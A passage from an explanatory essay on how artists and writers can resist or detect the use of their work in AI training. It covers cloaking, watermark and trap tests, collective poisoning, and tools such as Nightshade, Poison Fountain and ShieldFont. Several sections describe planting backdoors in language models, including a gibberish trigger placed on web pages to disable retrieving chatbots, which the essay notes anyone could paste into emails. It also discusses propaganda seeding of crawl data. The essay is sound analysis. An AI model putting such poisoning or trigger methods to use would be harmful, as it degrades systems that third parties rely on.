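where y is the original image, yᵢ is the image without artist i, and d is a measure of how different two images are. If the radius is small, no single artist was necessary for the image.

Across 24 such groups of models, trained on between 256 and 162,770 pictures, the average radius shrank as the training set grew, which the researchers call attribution decay. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, an image resembled a picture by the 15th-century painter Robert Campin, and removing his works clearly changed the image. In a model trained on 50,000 artworks, an image closely resembled a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of his works left the image almost unchanged.

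Dai and Gifford tested whether the radius falls only because a single artist makes up a smaller share of a larger collection. They divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 parts, so that each removal took out about 1% of the data whatever the size of the set. The radius still fell as the set grew. They suggest that a large collection contains the same features many times over, so the model can learn them from other pictures when some are removed. The earlier problem with unlearnable examples recurs here on a larger scale, with the redundancy now coming from other people's work as well as the artist's own.

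There is less evidence about artists than for the main result. Only two of the 24 groups treated all of an artist's works as one unit, and those two differed in both the kind and the amount of art. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) notes that dropping models leaves fewer models than retraining without the artist would. Having fewer models would normally make the images differ more, so it doesn't explain why they stay so similar. The radius fell in the same way in a check with full retraining, but that check used small models trained on at most 1,024 handwritten digits.

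More importantly for an illustrator, the study doesn't measure what happens when someone asks for her style by name. Its prompted models drew faces, and its art models produced a general sample of pictures. Few of those pictures would depend on any one artist. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) retrained diffusion models without one whole style and found that this affected pictures in that style more than removing the same number of pictures at random. This fits Feldman's finding that a model may depend on only a few examples to handle rare cases. Dai and Gifford themselves note that even very large models occasionally produce a near-copy of a training picture.

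Their result still implies a limit to partial protection. If removing all of an artist's works leaves a model's ordinary output unchanged, hiding a tenth of them won't change it either. Even hiding all of them may not stop the model from imitating a famous work. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai whether a model trained without any of David Hockney's pictures could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called the scenario speculative but said it could if traces of the painting, such as parodies, remained in the data.

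### An illustrator with 400 works

Suppose an illustrator has 400 works online and has cloaked the latest 40, so her coverage is 10%. A company first trains a base model on 600 million pictures. If all of her works are included, they make up 0.00007% of the training set, and the model can learn from 360 uncloaked ones. If each work has only a one in four chance of being included, the model still gets about 90 uncloaked works and 10 cloaked ones.

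What the model learns about her then depends mostly on the captions. If they rarely mention her name, the model can't connect it with her style, whether or not she uses cloaks. If they do mention it, the model learns the connection from the 360 plain works, and hiding the other 40 perfectly would reduce her contribution by only a tenth. She might achieve more by using the 40 to corrupt what the model associates with her name. Under the 2% rule from the Nightshade experiments, about seven altered pictures would be enough against her 360 plain ones, but that rule comes from common concepts, not from an artist's name.

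Next, someone fine-tunes the model on 20 of her works to copy her style. If he picks them at random, he gets two cloaked ones on average. He has a 12% chance of getting none and only about a 4% chance of getting at least five, which would match the 25% share in the Glaze experiment. But he has no reason to pick at random, since he can take works from before she started cloaking or use a detector such as LightShed to separate cloaked works from uncloaked ones. The table shows how many cloaked works he would have to accept as her coverage rises.

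| Cloaked works | Plain works | Cloaked works in a random 20 (average) | Fewest cloaked works in a chosen 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 300 | 5 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| 380 | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| 390 | 10 | 19.5 | 10 |
| 400 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If an artist has 400 works and a careful copier wants 20 to train on, he can avoid every cloaked work until she has cloaked more than 380, or 95%. Even if she cloaked 390, he could train on the remaining ten. Kang and colleagues cite several methods that can reproduce a style from a single picture, so one good uncloaked work could be enough. Deleting the old uncloaked works from her website would help only if nobody had kept copies.

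Her position is much better if the 40 cloaked works are in a new style that appears in none of the other 360. Her coverage of that style is 100%, as it was for the 50 people in the face-recognition test, so a copier who wants it has to use cloaked pictures. His success then depends on how well the cloaks work. If they were as uneven as the single method in Kang and colleagues' test, about seven of the 40 would have too little protection even before he tried to clean the pictures.

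## Marking a few works so that their use can be detected

An illustrator who marks a tenth of her works may be able to show that someone trained a model on the marked ones, even though cloaking a tenth wouldn't stop a copier from learning her style from the rest. A mark only has to shift some measurable quantity, such as the probability of a certain string, by more than chance is likely to, and doesn't have to change how the model behaves.

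### Ruling out chance

Suppose a novelist generates 1,000 random strings of characters. She picks one at random, hides it in the online copies of her stories, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later she ranks all the strings by the probability a language model assigns to them. Under the null hypothesis that the model never trained on the published string, nothing in the model distinguishes that string from the others, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places.

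The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If her string ranks seventh out of 1,000, p is 7 ÷ 1,000, or 0.007. The false-positive rate is how often her rule would lead her to accuse an innocent developer. If she accuses whenever the string is in the top ten, that rate is 1%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the rate is no higher than this for any model, so she doesn't need to know how the developer trained it.

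Weak results can also combine into stronger evidence. If ten stories carry separate marks, the probability that every mark lands in the top half of its own list by chance is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, although each result alone would occur by chance half the time.

The random draw is essential. Many researchers have tried to detect training on unmarked works by measuring how well a model predicts them, a method called membership inference. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that this can't serve as proof, because nobody knows how well the same model would have predicted the work without training on it. Articles published after the model's training are a poor comparison because they differ in date and subject. Unpublished drafts are less polished than the final text, and publication leads other texts to repeat a work's wording. Even if J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, with "Leo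 Osborne" just as likely, a model that never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name appears throughout Wikipedia and the news. A mark should therefore be meaningless and preferably invisible, so that nobody quotes it.

### Marks in pictures

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) marked pictures used to train classifiers. They chose a random direction u for each class and slightly changed the pixels so that the features of the marked pictures moved in that direction. Training on these pictures tilts the classifier's list of weights for that class, w, towards u. The tester measures the cosine of the angle between w and u. If the classifier never trained on the marks, this cosine averages zero with a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 512 features the standard deviation is 0.044, so a cosine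 of 0.1 or more has a probability of about 1%. The test combines the p-values for all classes, so a slight tilt in each is enough to detect that the marked pictures were used.

The researchers marked 1% of ImageNet, about 12,800 pictures or 13 per class, and trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch. The marking hardly changed the network's accuracy. When the network was trained on randomly chosen parts of each picture, the test for whether it had used the marked pictures gave a p-value below 0.0001. When training always used the centre of each picture, the p-value was about 0.22, too weak to show that the marked pictures had been used.

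This test requires the model's weights. A simpler test, which checks whether the loss is lower on marked pictures than on plain ones, worked only when about 20% of the pictures were marked. A tester who can see the model's probability for every class can instead train a second network to imitate the model and inspect that network's weights. This method detected the marks when 2% of the pictures carried them.

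Even 1% is far more than one artist could supply to a web-scale dataset, since 1% of 600 million pictures is six million. The method also doesn't apply directly to image generators, the models that worry artists most, because they have no list of weights for each class.

### Traps and random strings in text

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested whether text added to a book can reveal that a model was trained on it, much as mapmakers used to add a fictitious street to catch anyone who copied the map. The model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on three trillion tokens. They inserted a different machine-written sequence into each of 6,000 public-domain books, and in another 1,500 they repeated an excerpt from the book itself. The books with traps made up less than 0.04% of the training tokens.

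They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a trap from the training data scores higher than a similar sequence the model never trained on. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The score compares the model's loss on a sequence with another language model's loss on the same sequence, so the tester needs access to token probabilities. The table gives the results for the machine-written traps.

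| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The best result required 100,000 tokens of trap text per book, more than the 98,000 tokens in the average book. It also falls well short of proof for a single book, because the test would pick an unused sequence over the trap about one time in four. A publisher with 100 such books could get much stronger evidence. If she compared each trap with one unused sequence, she would expect the test to pick the trap about 75 times, and the probability of 75 or more by chance is about 3 in 10 million. With only ten books, the test would pick the trap seven or more times by chance 17% of the time.

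Three differences help explain why 1,000 copies of a trap leave such a faint trace when 250 documents can plant a backdoor. For a gibberish backdoor, the model only has to learn that anything may follow the trigger, while for a trap it has to learn 100 particular tokens. The model in the trap experiment also trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the backdoor experiment. Finally, all 1,000 copies of a trap were in the same book. If the training program cut an average book into sequences of 2,048 tokens, the copies fell into fewer than 100 sequences, and so into fewer than 100 training steps per pass through the book.

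Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, instead put the same random string in many documents. Like the novelist, they compared the model's loss on the published string with its losses on other random strings. With 256 marked documents, adding clean text weakened the mark in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly affected the mark in one with 410 million.

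Wei and colleagues also came close to auditing a real model. The training data of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, is mostly public and contains hashes, which look like random strings, in posts about programming. With a false-positive rate of up to 5%, they could detect hashes that occurred at least about 90 times in a corpus of 341 billion tokens. Even at 100 tokens each, 90 hashes would make up less than 0.000003% of the corpus. That false-positive rate is too high for an accusation, but some long hashes gave much stronger evidence. One that occurred only 12 times was ten standard deviations from the average for random strings.

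Two of the long hashes were frequent but hard to detect, and Wei and colleagues found that each was repeated many times within one document. This supports Souly and colleagues' guess that the number of training steps matters more than the number of copies. A creator would therefore do better to put a mark once in each of 100 articles than 100 times in one article.

### A secret that no document contains

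Traps and random strings appear word for word in the training data, so a developer can search for them or stop the model from repeating them. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, found a way around this. The owner of a dataset invents a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a short secret response, also random. Using a model of her own, she computes how training on this secret would adjust the weights. She then searches for other texts that would adjust them in nearly the same direction, by maximising

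cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_text),

where each ∇L is again the slope of the loss. Only these other texts go into the dataset. A model that trains on enough of them learns the secret response without ever training on it.

The tester enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point, so the model doesn't have to write the response itself. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a randomly chosen token is among those 20 with probability 20 ÷ 49,136, or about 0.0004. The probability that at least three out of five tokens are in the top 20 by chance is about 7 in 10 billion.

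Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the detection test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of ten billion tokens, or fewer than 500,000 tokens. That upper limit is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 backdoor documents. Scores on standard tests did not fall noticeably.

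The planted texts would probably not survive the cleaning that web pages go through, because they are strings of mostly unrelated words and a standard quality classifier rejected every one of them. To make them, the owner also needs the developer's tokenizer and the computing power to train a language model. Her model can be a different size from the developer's, since texts made with one size also worked on the others.

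### Tests that need only the answers

Most commercial chatbots show users only their answers, not the token probabilities behind them. Some programming interfaces reveal a little more. Bouaziz and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI's could return the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for their test but not for the tests by Meeus, Wei and their colleagues. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the creator publishes one of several watermarked rewordings of her text. The test is whether the model gives that version a higher probability than the others, so it also requires token probabilities.

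Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, report that STAMP's false-positive rate can exceed its stated level on models that never trained on the text. Their own method needs only the text a model produces. They choose 250 pairs of fairly common words at random, such as "below" and "prevent", and have a language model make small edits to a dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. Then they ask the suspect model for 20,000 new texts of the same kind. If the model never trained on the dataset, the chosen pairs should be no more likely than other pairs to appear together unusually often. The p-value is the probability that 250 randomly chosen pairs would show this pattern at least as strongly as theirs.

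They marked 1,000 questions from each of three standard tests and fine-tuned four models on them. When the training data contained only marked questions, the median p-value was below 0.01 for every model and test. For one of the tests, they also mixed the marked questions with research paper abstracts. The table gives the median p-value over five choices of word pairs.

| Model | Marked text only | 3.3% of tokens | 1.6% | 0.7% |
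|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

Clean text weakens this mark because it uses the same ordinary words in their normal patterns instead of in the marked pairs. The local share therefore matters, as it does for a common concept. Clean text doesn't weaken a random string in this way, but detecting the string requires access to the model's probabilities. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang did not test pretraining, where the share of marked text would usually be thousands of times smaller.

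Text that a language model writes can carry a mark too. One common watermark secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the green ones slightly more likely. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a second model on such text leaves a detectable trace in that model. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, detection can work when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked.

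### How a mark gets lost

Deduplication threatens any mark that depends on repetition. Most developers only remove duplicates of whole documents, which leaves a trap repeated within one book intact. Removing repeated passages would destroy the trap, but Meeus and colleagues note that this is expensive and can harm the model. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly so that a search for exact repeats misses them. A developer who knows what to look for could still remove them.

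Publishers can hide traps in parts of a web page that browsers don't display. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a crawler collected one such trap, but the developer's extraction software would also have to keep it. Marks made of random strings mostly disappear if the developer has a language model rewrite the pages. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) instead uses marks that steer a model towards certain topics, and reports an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing.

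Later training may also erase the mark. Gibberish backdoors can survive clean post-training, and Hu and colleagues found the same for a backdoor in an agent, but a small shift in the probability of one string may be more fragile. Wei and colleagues leave this question open, as do Bouaziz and colleagues.

### Harmless backdoors and gibberish on retrieved pages

Developers could also mark their own training data with canaries, which are strings or behaviours planted to find out whether a model picks them up. Zhang and colleagues, whose models kept a gibberish backdoor through post-training, suggest that companies deliberately plant harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in their large training runs. By testing the finished model, a company could learn which backdoors last. Researchers could try detection methods on it too, since the company, unlike outsiders, would know exactly what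 it had planted. Such a trial could also settle whether a few hundred documents are still enough to create a backdoor when the corpus has trillions of tokens, which academics can't afford to test.

The same researchers propose that publishers put the gibberish trigger on their web pages. Many chatbots retrieve web pages while answering a question and include them in the prompt, so a model with the backdoor would produce gibberish instead of a summary of such a page. Unlike a mark, the trigger would interfere with the use of a page when it is retrieved, even if the page was never in the training data.

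However, this protection works only on models that already have the backdoor, so someone first has to get enough poisoned text into their training data. The trigger would also have to be widely known for publishers to use it, so developers could delete it from every retrieved page. Anyone could also paste the trigger into a comment or an email to disable a chatbot that reads it. Zhang and colleagues tested the trigger after short instructions, not inside long retrieved pages, so the protection is still only a proposal.

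### What a positive test proves

In the lawsuits that Zhang, Das and colleagues discuss, including *New York Times* v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI, the plaintiffs typically relied on getting a model to reproduce parts of their works. This is strong evidence, but most works appear too rarely in the training data for a model to reproduce them. Some authors pointed instead to ChatGPT's summaries of their books, but it could have learned these from Wikipedia. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* still describes the lack of a rigorous forensic method as a critical obstacle in such cases. Marks could provide one only for future works, since creators have to add them before publication.

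A positive result from a sound test shows that the marked items influenced the model's training. It doesn't show where the developer got them, because a pirated copy of a story carries the same mark as the original. The influence can also be indirect. When Sablayrolles and colleagues trained one network to imitate another, the marks in the first network's training pictures were detectable in the second, so a developer's model may test positive after training on another model's output. The test also doesn't show that the developer used the creator's unmarked works, though that may be likely if they were on the same website as the marked ones.

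The p-value also has to account for every test that people ran. If 50 authors each test 20 models with a false-positive rate of 1%, they will make about ten false accusations even if no developer used their works. A negative result is only weak evidence that a developer didn't use a work, because a filter may have removed the mark and kept the story.

A positive test doesn't show that the works shaped any particular output. Dai and Gifford found that removing all of an artist's pictures from the training data can leave a generated image almost unchanged. A positive test also doesn't settle whether the training infringed copyright, because training on a protected work is not automatically an infringement, as Wei and colleagues note.

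## What a group of creators can achieve together

A single creator can rarely supply enough altered works to change what a large model does. If the 2% rule from the Nightshade experiments held for a model trained from scratch, corrupting a common concept would take about 20,000 pictures, or 20 each from a thousand illustrators. Researchers call such coordinated changes to training data algorithmic collective action, and they study how large a group has to be and what its members have to agree on.

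### A guarantee for small groups

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out the basic theory for classifiers. A company trains on items from a large population, each with features x (such as the text of a CV) and a label y (such as the job it suits). A fraction α of the population forms a group. Each member adds an agreed signal to her item, which turns x into g(x), and changes its label to the group's target, y*. The company then trains on the mixture

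P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P* is the distribution of the members' altered items and P₀ that of ordinary ones. The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier gives an ordinary item the label y* once someone adds the signal to it. The theory guarantees that

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Here ξ is the share of ordinary items that already carry the signal. Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over y* among those items, and it can't exceed 1. ε measures how far the classifier is from optimal, in the sense that its choices are the best possible for data whose label probabilities differ from the real ones by up to ε. In 2024, Hardt and colleagues corrected the part of their analysis that involves ε. The formula here follows the later statement in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues,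 2025).

An optimal classifier picks the most common label among training items with the same features. The members' items all have the label y*, so, as in the local-share argument, the group succeeds wherever those items outnumber the ordinary items that carry the signal but have another label.

Take a group of 0.5% whose signal occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary items. In the worst case Δ is 1, and with an optimal classifier (ε = 0) the bound is

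1 − (0.995/0.005) × 0.0001 ≈ 98%.

With ε = 0.1 it is still 97%. The guarantee weakens quickly if the signal is more common, as the table shows for Δ = 1 and ε = 0.

| Ordinary items with the signal | Guaranteed success of a 0.5% group | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | none | 9% |

If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is zero, and with an optimal classifier a group of any size is guaranteed to succeed, even a single member. In real training, however, 100 documents with a unique trigger failed to plant a backdoor, while 250 succeeded. A model trained on only a few examples of a signal is still far from optimal on it. The theory explains why a small share can be enough, but a group also needs some minimum number of items, which the formula does not give.

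### CVs and playlists

To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 25,000 freelancers' CVs to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. The simulated group members inserted a rarely used dash after every twentieth word of their CVs and changed the label to a target such as "web developer". When they altered well under 0.5% of the training CVs, or fewer than 125, the model consistently gave the target label to other CVs with the dash.

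Members who could change only the text had a harder task. They had to put the dash in about 10% of the CVs that already had the target label, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the target among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. An illustrator who writes her own captions has the advantage of controlling the label as well as the work, but she loses it if the developer replaces her captions with machine-written ones.

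Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tried a milder form of action. They imagined fans who want a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist and each add one of her songs to a playlist. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for its recommendations and trained it on almost a million Spotify playlists. They then measured amplification, the share of new playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of training playlists that the fans altered.

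| Playlists altered | Song in a random position | Song right after the playlist's rarest song |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 |

The highest amplification was about 25, when fans added the song to 0.025% of playlists. That is 40 times the amplification of an average song that occurs equally often, but the model still recommended the song for only about 0.6% of new playlists. Placement matters because almost half of the songs in the dataset occur in just one playlist. If a fan puts the new song after one of these, her playlist is the only evidence of what should follow the rare song.

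To find the rarest songs, the fans need to know how often each song occurs in the training data. When they used public stream counts instead, a group of 1% achieved more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with full information, and a group of 0.1% achieved about half.

A playlist model predicts the next song from the songs before it, much as a language model predicts the next token, so this is the closest thing to a test on a generative model. There has been little work on text or image generators since. ACA Workshop's *Oral presentations* lists the more than 40 papers accepted by a workshop on the subject. Judging by their titles, hardly any are about altering training data to steer a text or image generator.

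### Mistakes and rival groups

The theory assumes that every member carries out the plan correctly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with members who used the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places. With enough of these mistakes, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group making up 0.25% of the population, in which 10% of members made mistakes, did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did, even though the larger group had more members who followed the plan correctly (0.3% of the population against 0.225%). Members who make mistakes therefore seem to weaken the group's effect, presumably because their items teach the model something that competes with the signal.

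Separate groups can also unknowingly reduce each other's success. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Karahalios and colleagues had two groups plant different rare characters in CVs, each with its own target job. Either group alone succeeded almost every time, but when both acted, success could drop to nearly 25%. The software that splits text into tokens had treated the two characters as identical, so the model received one signal with two contradictory labels. When the groups used different characters but shared a target, neither noticeably reduced the other's success.

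Battiloro and colleagues add a term to the bound for this kind of conflict. With an optimal classifier, it lowers a group's guarantee by

(how often rival groups' items carry its signal) × (combined size of groups with other targets ÷ its own size).

If two groups of equal size use the same signal for different targets, the term is 1 × 1 and neither group has any guarantee left. If their items carry each other's signal only 1% of the time, each group's guarantee falls by one percentage point. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) develops a method for members to pool their data and estimate how common a signal is before they choose it, but this won't reveal what another group is planning.

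### Shared words and shared styles

For artists, the closest counterpart to planting a signal is corrupting a shared concept. To corrupt a common concept, the thousand illustrators with 20 altered pictures each would have to choose the same word. If they split up over 100 common words, each word would get 200 pictures, or 1% of what the 2% rule requires. A rare concept with only 10,000 clean pictures would need about 200 altered ones, so ten illustrators could corrupt it, and a hundred teams of ten could corrupt a hundred such concepts. These figures assume that every altered picture reaches the training set. If only one in four does, each illustrator has to publish 80.

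A group has difficulty hiding a style that many people outside it share. If a tenth of all fantasy illustrators cloak everything they publish, the model still learns what fantasy art looks like from the other nine tenths. A larger group also doesn't help a member hide her own distinctive style, since that depends on what share of her own work is cloaked.

Hardt and colleagues' theory has a version of this problem, in which a group wants a classifier to ignore some feature of the data. With an optimal classifier, success is at least

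1 − 2 × ((1 − α)/α) × τ,

where τ is the average amount by which the feature changes the probability of a label. If τ is 0.1, a group needs about 67% of the population for a guarantee of 90%, compared with 0.1% for planting a rare signal. A smaller group might still succeed, since the bound is only a guarantee, and generating pictures is not classification. But it does suggest why a minority can add an association much more easily than it can remove one that everybody else's data supports.

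A protection tool for a whole community also has to work for every member. Hönig and colleagues point out that copiers have an easier task, because an imitation method is useful to them even if it defeats the protection of only some artists.

### Who gains and who joins

An artist may prefer to let others do the work. Economists call this free riding, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), a study of collective action against privacy-preserving training, traces the idea to Mancur Olson's work on groups. Hardt and colleagues adapt Olson's argument. Joining costs c, a member's benefit is S(α), and a non-member gets a fraction γ of that benefit for nothing. Joining pays if S(α) − c is greater than γS(α), which means

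S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

Suppose the burden of joining equals a tenth of the value of complete success. If outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile for everyone once success exceeds 20%. If outsiders get 80%, the threshold is 50%. If they get 95%, the threshold is 200%, so joining is never worthwhile, however large the group is. Below the threshold, a union or an art website could subsidise early members until the group can sustain itself.

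How much outsiders gain depends on what the alterations do. If a group corrupts "fantasy art" in a generator, every fantasy illustrator faces less competition from it, whether or not she took part. γ is then close to 1, and free riding is a serious obstacle. The same is true if companies respond to the threat of poison by licensing all their pictures. But if developers detect altered pictures and discard them, only the members' work stays out of the model. And a hobbyist who finds one illustrator's portfolio cloaked may copy an outsider's work instead, which leaves the outsider worse off and gives her a reason to join.

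Freelancers and musicians have a more direct incentive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) show in *Performative Prediction* that if a platform's promotion adds β to an item's revenue, members who plant a signal to get promoted gain at least S(α) × β on average. Outsiders gain nothing unless they learn and copy the signal, so a group that recruits openly may lose its advantage. Artists can expect no comparable payment, and many probably act on principle, which Olson's calculation leaves out.

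### Current campaigns

Some campaigns don't alter data. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, describes "data strikes", in which people delete or withhold their work. Fan fiction writers have taken stories offline, and some have written sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data. Artists on the website DeviantArt posted coordinated "No AI Art" images, which ACA Workshop's *About the workshop* describes as a way to voice grievances to the platform.

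Nightshade is the best-known tool for poisoning training data in protest, but the number of people who download it does not measure how many altered pictures are online or how many of them target the same concept. Nobody has measured an effect on a commercial image generator.

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, has a different purpose. Its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). The project asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty text and code. An anonymous member told *The Register* that the people behind it work for major US AI companies.

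The 250-document experiment inspired Poison Fountain, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which describes the experiment as showing that a few documents can degrade a model's quality. This overstates the result, because those documents did not affect the models' ordinary output. In the theory's terms, Poison Fountain's supporters plant no signal, because its assorted errors have no common target. Much of the material gets past public filters, but no one has shown that it made a model worse.

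ShieldFont, a free web font that became widely known in July 2026, shows readers a text's original words while the page's source code contains altered ones. A reader might see "the school closed in May" where the source has "the bridge closed in May". Most large-scale scrapers collect the source without displaying the page, so they get the altered sentence. The Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype made the font in a project that began in October 2025, according to Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*.

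The font's makers say that it is "not an anti-AI project" and that publishing a text is not the same as consenting to its use. They complain that scrapers routinely ignore robots.txt, the file websites use to tell crawlers what to leave alone. Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* reports that in the makers' tests, 55.8% of altered passages no longer made the same factual claim, and some altered text got through public filtering pipelines. Neither test involved training a model on the text.

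The font probably works better for withholding text than for poisoning a model. The current version replaces common English nouns, and those nouns appear correctly so often in a large corpus that a few thousand altered pages would hardly change what a model learns about them. If all users adopt the standard substitutions, their errors reinforce each other, but a developer has to work out only one mapping to undo them. The toolkit also lets each site make a private mapping, which forces a developer to decode every site separately, but then the errors are no longer consistent across sites. The makers accept that someone determined to scrape a particular site could inspect the font and reverse the changes, but they aim to make mass scraping slower and more expensive.

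### Poisoning as protest

Supporters of these tools argue that an altered picture or page harms only developers who train on it, and that the creator never agreed to that training. They can add that polite requests have failed and that most illustrators can't afford a lawsuit. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues also object to the usual terms "attackers" and "defenders", because they imply that every machine-learning system deserves defending.

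A corrupted model often harms people who had no part in scraping the data. Someone who asks an image model for a dog and gets a cat loses little, but running a program with a bug that a model learned from Poison Fountain could do much more harm. University researchers and small companies also train on scraped data, and they are less able to pay for cleaning it than the large companies that most artists have in mind. The playlist experiment shows that collective action need not do this kind of harm. Even when fans altered more than 3% of playlists, their song replaced a relevant recommendation less than 15% of the time, and no other artist lost out disproportionately. A cloak that works also has a narrow effect, since it spoils only the imitation of the artist's work.

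ShieldFont also causes problems for readers. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, normally use a page's underlying text, as do search engines and translation tools. A blind visitor may hear the altered version unless the website supplies the original words separately, but a scraper can then collect those words too.

Anyone with a message to spread can use the same methods. By November 2025, Common Crawl had stored about 40,000 English-language items from Pravda, a Russian propaganda network, up from 37 a year earlier, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab predicts that this will skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but has not measured the effect. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also warn that a star with many fans could use their method to crowd out the unknown musicians it was meant to help. Defences against such campaigns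 will also filter out some protests, because filters can't detect why someone altered a page.

Whether poison gives creators bargaining power depends on how developers respond. They can filter altered items, buy licences, or rely on sources they trust. Cheap and accurate filters weaken the threat, and filters that restore the original picture remove it. Many artists want licensing, and a group can sell clean originals with reliable captions. But it can't offer to end the damage as a union can end a strike, because altered copies stay in web archives after a deal.

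A shift to trusted sources might not help independent creators much either. A company that wants safe data in bulk will find it simpler to sign with a picture agency or a large publisher than with thousands of illustrators. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* notes that technology platforms have long enforced copyright for powerful corporations at the expense of independent artists. Illustrators would be easier to deal with if they negotiated as a group, which requires members and a common licence more than it requires poisoning.
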